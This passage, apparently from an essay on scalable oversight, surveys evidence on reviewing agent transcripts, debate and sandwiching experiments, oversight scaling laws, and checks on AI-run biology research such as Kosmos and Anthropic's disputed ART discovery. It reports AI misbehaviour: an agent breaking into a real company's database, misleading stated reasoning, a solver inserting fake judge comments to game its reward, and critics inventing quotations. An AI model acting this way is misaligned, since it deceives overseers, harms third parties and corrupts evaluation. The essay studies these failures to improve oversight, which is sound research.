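Of the four ways that reading can fail, having too many transcripts to read caused the most harm. Both companies had records of the misconduct but learned of it late, and Anthropic's January incident was in a set of transcripts that its first search didn't cover. The volume is likely to grow. In informal polls that The Indian Express cites from METR's November report, Anthropic staff using its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

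Length made review harder in some cases than in others. Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the three transcripts it studied most closely contain 5,284 actions in total. A person reading sixty actions an hour would need about 88 hours to read them all, which is practical after an attack on a real company but not as a routine check. A partial reading could easily have missed the problem, because Opus 4.7 worked on its proper target until it found the real company at action 1,816 of 2,074.

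There is much less evidence that the work was beyond the reviewers' expertise. METR's difficulties came mostly from missing context and too little time. Once investigators had found the important passages, they could usually explain what an agent was doing. A commenter in the same discussion thinks the reasoning is getting harder to read but is still "reasonably human-legible". Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, but knowing more about computer security wouldn't have settled that.

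Misleading text is the more serious problem for Hubinger's view. Mythos 5 put its bad reasoning in the chain of thought, as he said models did, but Anthropic's staff read it and took it for an honest mistake. They could follow what the model did, but they needed reruns and comparisons to learn how little its stated reason explained. They were in a hurry the first time, though, and a slower reading might have raised the same doubts.

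Another commenter in the discussion worries that when agents coordinate, each agent's transcript may look harmless on its own, and the monitors' summaries may play down anything suspicious. The agents at Hugging Face discussed their plans openly on a message board, so anyone who read it could see that they were coordinating. Agents that divided up a task without discussing it would leave much less evidence of coordination.

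People could recognise the misconduct in all of these incidents, because an agent that breaks into a company's database has plainly gone too far. Misconduct is harder to recognise when an agent removes three samples from a biology dataset, since that may be exactly what it should do. Neither investigation could have found misconduct that its reviewers were unable to recognise, so we can't infer from these incidents how many others people would have read and wrongly approved.

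## Can a weaker judge with help find the right answer?

Researchers measure how often judges approve bad work by testing them on questions whose answers the researchers know but the judges don't. They give the judges a model's help and count how often the judges reach the right answer.

### Sandwiching

Researchers call the usual design sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use the model, without help from experts, to do a task they couldn't do reliably alone. Experts check the results once the non-experts think they have succeeded. The non-experts are in much the same position as people overseeing a model that surpasses everyone, except that experts can tell them afterwards whether they were right.

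Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022 that used an answer key in place of the experts. Participants could chat with a language model while answering 100 multiple-choice questions. One group answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test, and had five minutes for each story of about 5,000 words.

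| Correct answers | Exam questions | Reading test |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone. Participants learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic. They also learned to restart the conversation and ask again to see whether the answer changed.

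Their confidence was less reliable. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, so people went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. The combined vote was as confident as the scale allowed on 84 of the 100 questions but was right on only 81% of those, so the group was almost certain of a wrong answer on about 16.

The experiment was also easier than real oversight. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could see which ways of using the model worked. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each of the two groups of five, because those two people had outperformed the model without help. The design requires judges weaker than the model, but leaving out the strongest participants makes it harder to notice cases where help is useless.

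### Debates about a text the judge can't see

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) made the same reading test harder by hiding the story from the judge. Two debaters who had read it argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong answer in the other half.

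The debaters and judges were 19 people at New York University, mostly from its debate team. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the debater and the adviser. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then used only models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive one.

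| Study | Debaters | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

With skilled debaters, judges who had not read the story were nearly as accurate as people who had. Both teams put the readers' accuracy at around 90%. In the human debates, judges saw on average only 3.5% of the text.

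In a 2023 test with GPT-4, debate had no advantage over a single adviser, apparently because GPT-4 was so unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. With GPT-4 as the only adviser, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human advisers were much better at deceiving the judge, and succeeded in 40% of the sessions in which they defended the wrong answer.

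The mistakes also suggest that debate might work better, and consultancy worse, as models improve. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, a dishonest adviser had kept the decisive evidence from them. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use good evidence. Greater skill should make the first kind of mistake more common and the second rarer. Khan and colleagues found that selecting for more persuasive arguments did make judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

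Consultancy is a harsh comparison, though, because it has the model argue for the wrong answer half the time, and a real model is wrong less often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a judge who watches a debate about each answer reaches the right verdict 84% of the time. She would be right more often if she accepted every answer. But 98% of the answers she accepts after a debate are right. She also rejects nearly a quarter of all answers, and 63% of those are right. The judge is therefore useful for overseeing this model only if somebody can recheck the answers she rejects.

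### When the judge sees the same evidence

A judge who can't see the story has an unusual disadvantage, because she could answer the question easily if a debater showed her the right passage. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested whether debate also helps a judge who has all the information but less skill (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024). They used nine sets of questions, on subjects including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and the same model or weaker ones as judges.

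Debate beat consultancy on every set of questions. When the judge couldn't see a source text, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, but it didn't beat giving the judge the text. On most of the other sets, debate had little or no advantage over a judge answering without help.

Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use them. A single adviser convinced the judge equally often whether the adviser's answer was right or wrong, so training it on the judge's verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. In a debate, the judge accepted correct choices slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

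The judges were all models, and the researchers suspected that developers had trained them to answer questions rather than to judge arguments. Two years later, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested both people and models as judges of debates without hidden texts (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026).

Their human judges were non-experts who chose between two claims about an unfamiliar development in science or technology. For example, one claim might imply that commercial supersonic aircraft once flew, and the other that they never existed. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 then argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each.

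Accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. With a single adviser, it fell from 51% to 49%. The rise was statistically significant, but the debate group had started below chance, so guessing at random would also have raised its accuracy, to 50%. Its final accuracy was also far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported.

Judges' confidence was also less informative in Carro and colleagues' study. When Khan and colleagues kept only judgements made with at least 75% confidence, they retained 65% of them, and 94% of those were right. Carro and colleagues needed a threshold of 85% confidence to reach 75% accuracy, and only 28% of judgements met it. The obvious difference is that Khan and colleagues' judges could see verified quotations from a text that settled the question, though the questions and participants also differed.

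Model judges gave mixed results. When the researchers gave them no starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but cut the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Developers who replace human judges with a cheap model can't assume that it will benefit from debate as people do.

Adding judges helped when the judges were people who voted separately. With their votes combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Larger panels of models did no better than small ones. When a panel consisted of copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one.

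Some of the variation may depend on what the debaters know, since a critic that knows no more than the judge can only add arguments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that untrained debaters help only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, citing experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

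### Critics that invent flaws

OpenAI accounted for the risk of invented flaws when it tested the bug-finding critic that Leike described. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) explains that one critique might identify a serious bug but also make a false claim, while another might contain only two minor quibbles and no errors. A single score would hide this difference, so contractors rated separately how comprehensive each critique was and whether it included invented bugs or nitpicks.

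Invented bugs matter most when real ones are rare. Suppose one program in ten has a serious bug, and the critic reports it in 80% of those programs but also reports an imaginary bug in 20% of the sound ones. Only 31% of the programs it flags will have a real bug. A programmer who can run the code will soon find out which ones. A reviewer who can't run it must either reject a lot of good work or start ignoring the critic.

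Developers can instead train the model to write answers that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the checkability training described earlier also makes answers easier for people to check. As training continued, people with limited time became more accurate at checking solutions from the "helpful" model, which wrote correct ones, but less accurate at checking those from the "sneaky" model, which wrote incorrect ones.

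Writing for a small model also made correct answers clearer to people. But the same training produced a model that was good at misleading them. If some answers in the developers' key were wrong, the "helpful" model would also learn to make those errors look convincing.

### How large a gap can a judge bridge?

These experiments each test only a few pairs of judge and model. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tries to predict how oversight changes as the gap between them grows. The paper treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable system, and gives each player an Elo rating, as in chess. The overseer wins with probability

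P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_system − R_overseer)/400))

If the system is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins about 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one oversight game, while a separate rating measures general capability. Engels assumes that a player's skill at a game stays flat while the player is too weak to play properly, then rises linearly with general capability, and levels off when there is nothing more to gain. A 400-point gap in general capability can therefore mean a small or large gap in skill at a particular game. If each 100 points of general capability added only 20 points of skill for both players, the skill gap would be 80 points and the overseer would win 39% of the time.

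A developer can also try to cross the gap in several steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The table shows the chance that every step succeeds across a gap of 400 points in general capability. It assumes that the steps are independent, that the rules of the game give the overseer an advantage worth 300 points, and that each point of general capability adds one point of skill at the game.

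| Number of steps | Chance at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 72% | 38% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |

Smaller steps are safer individually, but each one adds another opportunity to fail. In this invented game, two steps are best.

Engels fitted the framework to results from four games between language models. For nested oversight across a 400-point gap in general capability, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a war game. All four rates were lower when the overseen system was stronger.

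Debate did much better than the other games, but a method that fails nearly half the time isn't good enough to rely on alone. The numbers also deserve little weight outside these games, because they depend on the assumptions that one number captures general capability and that the straight-line relationship continues to hold for stronger models. For instance, a new technique for hiding backdoors could make a model better at the backdoor game without changing its general rating.

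### What persuasive models do to a judge

Whether a weaker judge can find the right answer also depends on how well models argue for false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with unusually persuasive people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Members of the public rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

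The elite debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The gap closed when the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed, but not when the debaters were coached with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits.

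These claims persuaded people whether or not they were accurate. People were also very bad at telling when they were being misled, since their sense that the other side had made things up barely correlated with the share of false claims in the conversation.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar problem on questions that do have right answers. When people were unsure, models could persuade them of a falsehood as easily as of the truth. People who were already confident in the truth were harder to mislead, but confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

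This is serious evidence against relying on a conversation with one model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. A biologist who asks her agent to defend its report is in that position too.

The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is much weaker evidence against debate, because it gave each person only one persuader, with no equally skilled opponent to object. The topics were policy stances without an agreed right answer, and participants had no quotations certified as genuine. Khan and colleagues tested a judge who had both an opponent's objections and certified quotations, and found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate.

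Genuine quotations aren't enough to keep a judge from being misled when there is no opposing debater. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human advisers working alone showed judges more genuine quoted text per round than the two debaters combined. The advisers still deceived judges in 40% of the sessions where they argued for the wrong answer. They could choose passages that supported their answer and leave out any that didn't.

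An opponent also helps when there are too many claims for the judge to check. Suppose an adviser makes 37 claims, four of them false, and the judge has time to check three. If she picks them at random, she has about a 30% chance of finding a false one. An opponent that knew which were false could point her to one.

A check can still pass a false claim, or a person can carry it out incorrectly, and the guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* depend on how often each happens. If those rates are 10% and 5%, a false claim gets through one check at most 15% of the time and two independent checks at most about 2% of the time.

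### Training the debaters to win

Reinforcement learning puts much more pressure on a judge than selecting the most persuasive of 16 arguments does. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and earned more reward the more often the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

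In the ordinary version, reward kept rising while the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. This stability is valuable on tasks without an answer key, where a developer can't tell when to stop training. The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

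(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the difference.

The critic could also cheat. In early runs with no length limit, it won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers solved this by penalising critiques over a word limit, which they varied from 50 to 150. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. A drawback of the limits is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

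The critic cheated more when the judge was weaker. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply restored much of the judge's accuracy, although the solver used part of its reply to make accusations in capital letters. Certified quotations would have prevented the invented ones, but not false claims about what the problem meant.

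Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned slowly, although a similar model learned to recognise correct solutions well when it didn't have to persuade anyone. So the critic could work out which solutions were correct but struggled to convince this particular judge. Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but whether that holds may therefore depend as much on the judge as on the debaters.

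These results make debate look more practical than it did in 2024, since debate helped a judge that lacked skill rather than information. However, the judge could already solve about two-thirds of the problems alone. In a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, on easier mathematics, solvers also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

### From test questions to a biologist's data

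The dispute over gene K resembles the reading-test debates, because the biologist knew what a quality score meant and only needed to see the right line of the file. The experiments with hidden texts give her good reason to expect debate to help with questions like this.

They are much weaker evidence about a dispute over whether a new statistical method is valid, where she lacks skill rather than information. The closest evidence comes from the debates without hidden texts, where the effect ranged from a modest gain to a loss, and from the mathematics training, where debate mainly prevented a decline.

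These experiments depend on questions with known answers, which are unusually clear-cut. Khan and colleagues used only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the same answer. Researchers with an answer key can also check whether a rule such as a word limit is working. On a task without clear answers, a developer would notice a critic that won almost every debate, but probably not one that won a few more than it should.

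The debaters may also have been too easy on the judges. Apart from the trained models of 2026, they were people with limited practice or models following a prompt. Kenton and colleagues told some of their models to mislead the judge, but the solver learned to ignore the instruction because correct answers earned more reward. They call this a mild test. A model that had learned deception in earlier training might be harder to change.

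None of these experiments had a judge assess an agent's run of thousands of rounds. The stories Khan and colleagues used were about 7,000 tokens long, so a judge with the text could have read one in under an hour. The researchers left open whether debate would work with much more evidence. A closer test would have working biologists judge long analyses with deliberately hidden flaws, with one debater trained to keep the biologists from noticing the flaws and another trained to point them out.

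## Can long biology research runs be verified?

A proof checker or a software test can often settle a question in minutes, but testing a result in biology may take new animals and several months, and the outcome can still fit two explanations. A biologist overseeing a long run can't test every claim in the laboratory, so she has to rely on checks that take less time and fewer resources for most of the work.

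### One run, step by step

Suppose she gives the agent the forty tissue samples again and asks how the drug works. The times below are rough estimates for a small run.

The agent starts with the literature and cites forty papers. A graduate student can check whether each paper supports the sentence that cites it, which takes ten hours at 15 minutes a paper. Noticing a paper that the agent should have cited but didn't is harder, and usually requires someone who already knows the field.

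Next, the agent cleans the data. Software can list every change in seconds, but someone who knows how the lab ran the experiment has to judge each one. Judging three dropped samples might take an hour. The pattern of removals rarely shows whether they were justified. If the agent dropped three of the forty samples for reasons unrelated to the drug, all three would come from the treated group about 12% of the time.

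The agent then chooses a statistical model. A statistician can spend two days fitting reasonable alternatives to see whether they identify the same genes. The statistician also needs to know how many models the agent tried before the one it reported, which is in the transcript but may not be in the report.

Interpretation has no standard procedure. The agent might see that many of the affected genes help to repair DNA and conclude that the drug damages DNA. A specialist can think of other explanations and check whether the data rule them out. This might take an afternoon, or a month if another specialist disagrees with her.

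Finally, the agent proposes an experiment. The head of the lab can judge in an hour whether it is feasible and whether any outcome would count against the agent's explanation, but running the experiment takes weeks or months.

Before anyone starts the experiment, these checks take five people about 30 hours.

### How errors build up

If a conclusion depends on 50 steps, each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is

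0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

If a run has 50 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 61%. At 95% per step the chance falls to 8%, and at 99.9% it rises to 95%. Reviewers who catch and fix nine in ten errors would also raise the 61% to 95%, because they would cut the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%.

Errors often come in groups, as they did in the software repairs that Rahman and colleagues studied. If each step is 99% reliable, a 50-step run has half an error on average. If those errors came in groups of five, about 90% of runs would have none, and the rest would have about five each. The formula therefore probably underestimates both the share of runs without errors and the number of errors in the other runs. It also treats every error as fatal, although many don't change the conclusion.

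### What Kosmos got right and wrong

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI research agent of the same name, built by the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad question. In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten literature searches and data analyses in parallel, adds summaries of the results to a shared record, and uses that record to plan the next cycle. A run lasts up to 12 hours and involves, on average, 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. It ends with three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or a notebook (a file that contains code and its output).

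Mitchener and colleagues estimate how long a person would need for the same work, allowing 15 minutes per paper and two hours for each of the 166 data analyses in an average run:

1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2 = 707 hours

That is about four months of full-time work. Research groups that collaborated on the project estimated about six. Both figures are estimates of effort, not quality, but the first also gives a rough idea of how much work a complete check would take.

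Checking only the reports takes much less time. Each discovery contains about 25 claims that rest on eight or nine of the agent's tasks, so three or four discoveries rest on about 30 tasks. A specialist who spent two hours on each task could check them all in 60 hours. But the average run has about 200 tasks, and she would learn nothing about the other 170, some of which may have been failed attempts to find the reported effect.

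To measure accuracy, the researchers took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to confirm or refute each one with their own analysis or literature search. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and the total.

| Kind of statement | Rated accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
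| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The raters didn't see Kosmos's code or the papers it cited. This kept a polished notebook from swaying them, but they judged only whether a statement was true, not whether Kosmos had good grounds for it. They rated only 19 interpretations, so the true accuracy rate for that category could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. Edison chose the three reports and called them representative. If the overall accuracy rate holds in other reports, about five of the 25 claims behind a typical discovery are wrong.

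Kosmos can analyze data well and still draw too strong a conclusion. In a run on cooled mouse brains, its estimates for the 15 most important chemicals were almost identical to those of the human team that had collected the data. Kosmos then concluded that the brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making more from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the amounts were measured at a single moment, so the data can't establish how fast the brains made anything.

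Kosmos was therefore weakest at interpretation, and checking interpretations requires the scarcest experts. Mitchener and colleagues say no automated method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, new and important. Kosmos used 2025 models, so newer systems may do better. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* lists several research tools companies have launched since, including Anthropic's Claude Science and OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind.

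### Rerunning the code

Rerunning the agent's code is the cheapest check, but a mistake in the method will survive it, as one of Kosmos's own discoveries illustrates.

Kosmos was looking for genetic variants that protect against type 2 diabetes, and it invented a score to rank them:

score = P × (1 + C + E)

P is the probability that the variant itself affects the risk of diabetes. C gives up to three points for other kinds of data that agree with this. E gives one point if the variant is predicted to disrupt a site where a protein attaches to DNA, and another if ChIP-seq, a laboratory method for mapping such sites, supports the prediction.

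Mitchener and colleagues report that the highest-scoring variants were 3.3 times as likely as the lowest-scoring ones to have ChIP-seq support, and present this as confirmation that the ranking works. But variants get an extra point for ChIP-seq support, so at least part of the difference is built into the score. Rerunning the code would not reveal this, because it would give 3.3 again. A reader can find the problem in a few minutes by comparing the formula with the claim, yet Mitchener and colleagues, who include experts in the field, left it in.

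Rerunning the agent is a different check from rerunning its code. Mitchener and colleagues warn that separate Kosmos runs may not reach the same discoveries, and that results depend on how the scientist words the question and prepares the data. So a second run that finds something else doesn't refute the first.

A second run that agrees with the first can also be weak support. To check a finding about ageing neurons, the researchers prompted their analysis agent to confirm it in several runs. The runs could all share a blind spot, and an agent told to confirm something may try too hard to do so. The researchers got better evidence from another group's data, which showed the same pattern but a smaller effect.

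### Blinded reanalysis

In a blinded reanalysis, a second analyst gets the raw data and the question but not the agent's answer. A colleague can also relabel the treated and untreated animals as groups A and B, so that the analyst has to decide which samples to exclude before knowing which choice would make the drug look more effective. The reanalysis takes about as long as the original analysis would have taken a person, which could be days for one result but months for a whole Kosmos run.

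Mitchener and colleagues compared Kosmos with human analysts on a question about heart scarring. Both used genetic differences between people to estimate which proteins affect it. Of the 32 proteins that passed the threshold, 31 appeared in both analyses, and both ranked SOD2 first.

Agreement this close is good evidence that Kosmos carried out the method correctly. It is weaker evidence that the method was right, because the instructions specified which software packages to use and both analyses relied on the same data, so a bias in the data would have affected both.

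The comparison also leaves out how Kosmos reached its answer. One part of its analysis failed because very small probabilities were rounded to zero in the data file, which led Kosmos to treat thousands of variants as the leading candidate. Kosmos didn't fix this and switched to another method, which gave an answer close to the human one. Someone who compared only the final results would have missed the failure.

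### Predictions registered in advance

To separate real effects from chance ones, the biologist can make the agent write down its predictions, lock them, and test them on animals whose data it hasn't seen.

Suppose the drug affects 200 genes and has no effect on 4,000 others. The agent detects 80% of the real effects and, at the usual threshold, mistakes 5% of the unaffected genes for affected ones. Its first list has 160 real effects and 200 false ones, so 44% are real. The agent registers all 360 genes as predictions. In the new animals, 128 of the real effects and ten of the false ones pass again, so 93% of the genes that pass both tests are real effects.

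Registration works only if the agent couldn't already know the outcome. If the second dataset is public, the model may have seen it in training. If the file is on the same server, the agent may be able to open it early. The same flaw can affect both datasets. If the drug makes samples decay faster in the freezer, genes that respond to decay will pass in both datasets.

Many discoveries also begin with a surprise, which the agent can't register in advance. Once it has an explanation for the surprise, it can register the explanation's predictions before testing them.

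### Planted errors and shuffled labels

The biologist can also use planted errors, as Leike recommends, to estimate how many errors her reviewers miss. Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors in the data by swapping labels, duplicating samples and altering measurements. The reviewers find 14 of them, or 70%, along with seven errors that nobody planted. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the data had about ten natural errors, and about three remain. With only 20 planted errors, though, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%.

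Shuffling the labels can test an agent's interpretation of its data, which is otherwise hard to check. If someone assigns "treated" and "untreated" to the samples at random, the data contain no drug effect for the agent to explain. An agent that still reports a mechanism has made one up from noise, and a non-specialist can recognize this. Testing the agent on twenty shuffled datasets would take twenty extra runs and give a rough rate of invented mechanisms.

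She can't learn from this rate whether the mechanism in the real report is right. The agent might also notice that the labels make no sense and be more careful than usual.

### What a laboratory assay can confirm

An assay is a laboratory measurement, for example of gene K's activity in a new group of treated animals. It is the closest thing biology has to an outcome check, because its result doesn't depend on how convincing the agent's report is. But when an assay doesn't show the predicted result, the reason is often unclear. The agent may have been wrong about gene K, or the lab may have used the wrong dose or measured the gene a day too late.

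A successful assay can confirm a conclusion that the agent reached by a bad method. The agent might have dropped three good samples to make gene K look affected, and the drug might affect gene K anyway. The assay would then come out positive, giving the biologist no reason to look at round 14. Dropping those samples could also have wrongly put thirty other genes on the list.

Kosmos proposed that a genetic variant changes how much of the protein SOD2 the body makes, by disrupting a site where a small RNA molecule attaches. Mitchener and colleagues found that the variant doesn't overlap any predicted site for that molecule. If an experiment shows that SOD2 reduces scarring of the heart, Kosmos will have been right about the protein, whether or not it was right about the variant.

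One correct prediction is only modest evidence that an AI agent reasoned well. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a correct prediction 80% of the time and unsound reasoning 40% of the time. If a biologist initially thinks the agent's reasoning is equally likely to be sound or unsound, one assay confirming a prediction raises the chance that it was sound to 67%. Confirming five separate predictions raises it to 97%, but only if those five were all the predictions she tested. If she tested twenty and only five succeeded, the full set of results would be strong evidence that the reasoning was unsound.

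A long series of assays takes a lot of laboratory time, and agents produce candidates much faster than people can test them. If one day of searching produces 20 candidates and each needs three months of a scientist's time, testing them all takes five years of work. Yuval Elani, a biochemical technologist at Imperial College London, told CNN in a report carried by Scripps News that robots aren't close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

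### A disputed discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first discovery from its new biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) credits Claude with the find, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The scientists had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent noticed a long row of repeated DNA next to one of the enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

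Outside biologists can check some of this. The repeats are in public data, so confirming that they exist should take hours at most. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues also report, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that the repeats are highly active during infection and produce separate pieces of RNA. Checking that laboratory result requires more equipment.

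That assay supports the idea that the repeats have a function, but nobody knows what it is. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that the assay doesn't establish whether the RNA interacts with the enzyme. It adds that a 2021 study had already described the enzyme and the stretch of DNA beside it in one such virus. Anthropic's claim to novelty rests on recognising the repeats and connecting them with the enzyme and a neighbouring gene.

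Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had already made essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he also said the group had been sharing its research with Claude. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian-language summary of the New York Times's reporting, says that Mestre dates his discovery of the enzymes to 2022. He says his group identified the associated RNA more than a year before the announcement, using the same experimental data that Anthropic says Claude found by itself. He had uploaded to Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes.

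Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude hadn't trained on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre told CNN that he couldn't show that Anthropic took his work and wasn't claiming it had done so deliberately. He thinks that either his material somehow reached the model in training or, more plausibly, the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his unpublished work.

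Coincidence is also a reasonable explanation, since separate groups often reach the same result. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

Mestre can show what he uploaded and when, but he can't search Claude's training data. The agents' search used about 210 million tokens, which would take a person roughly five working years to read even if they were all ordinary prose.

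Yoon and colleagues say the transcripts show an agent examining raw DNA and recognising the repeats, which they trace to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it less likely that the agent was simply recalling Mestre's manuscript. It doesn't explain why the agent selected these repeats to report, and something it had learned in training could have influenced that choice. The evidence also doesn't establish how much the human scientists contributed. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

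Mitchener and colleagues faced a similar doubt about one Kosmos run, because the finding it reproduced was already online. They repeated the run with models whose training had ended before the finding appeared, and got the main results again. Anthropic could try the same test with a model trained before Mestre uploaded anything. Success would be strong evidence that Claude didn't need his work, but failure would be hard to interpret because the older model would also be less capable.

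The repeats exist regardless of who found them first. But if Claude recognised them without help, biologists can expect similar searches to find more systems that nobody has noticed. They should expect much less from the next 950 agents if Claude relied on Mestre's drafts or on close guidance from experts.

### If people can't understand the science

A biologist can understand ART once an agent has pointed it out, but Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* considers discoveries that people couldn't understand even after an agent reported them. Agents might describe their results in concepts that have no human equivalent, or write them up in a form meant for other agents. The essay compares this to chess, where players trust the best programs because they win, even though the programs make moves that grandmasters can't fully explain.

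Chess players can judge their play by whether they win, but science often has no test that clear. The essay's main concern is that useful discoveries will go unused because they are buried in a mass of output that no laboratory, clinic or regulator can interpret.

One reply is that medicine already relies on treatments researchers don't fully understand, such as metformin, a diabetes drug that has been in use for about 70 years and taken by millions of people. But the essay argues that metformin came out of a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine through animal studies to clinical trials, and that discoveries by AI systems may not have such a history.

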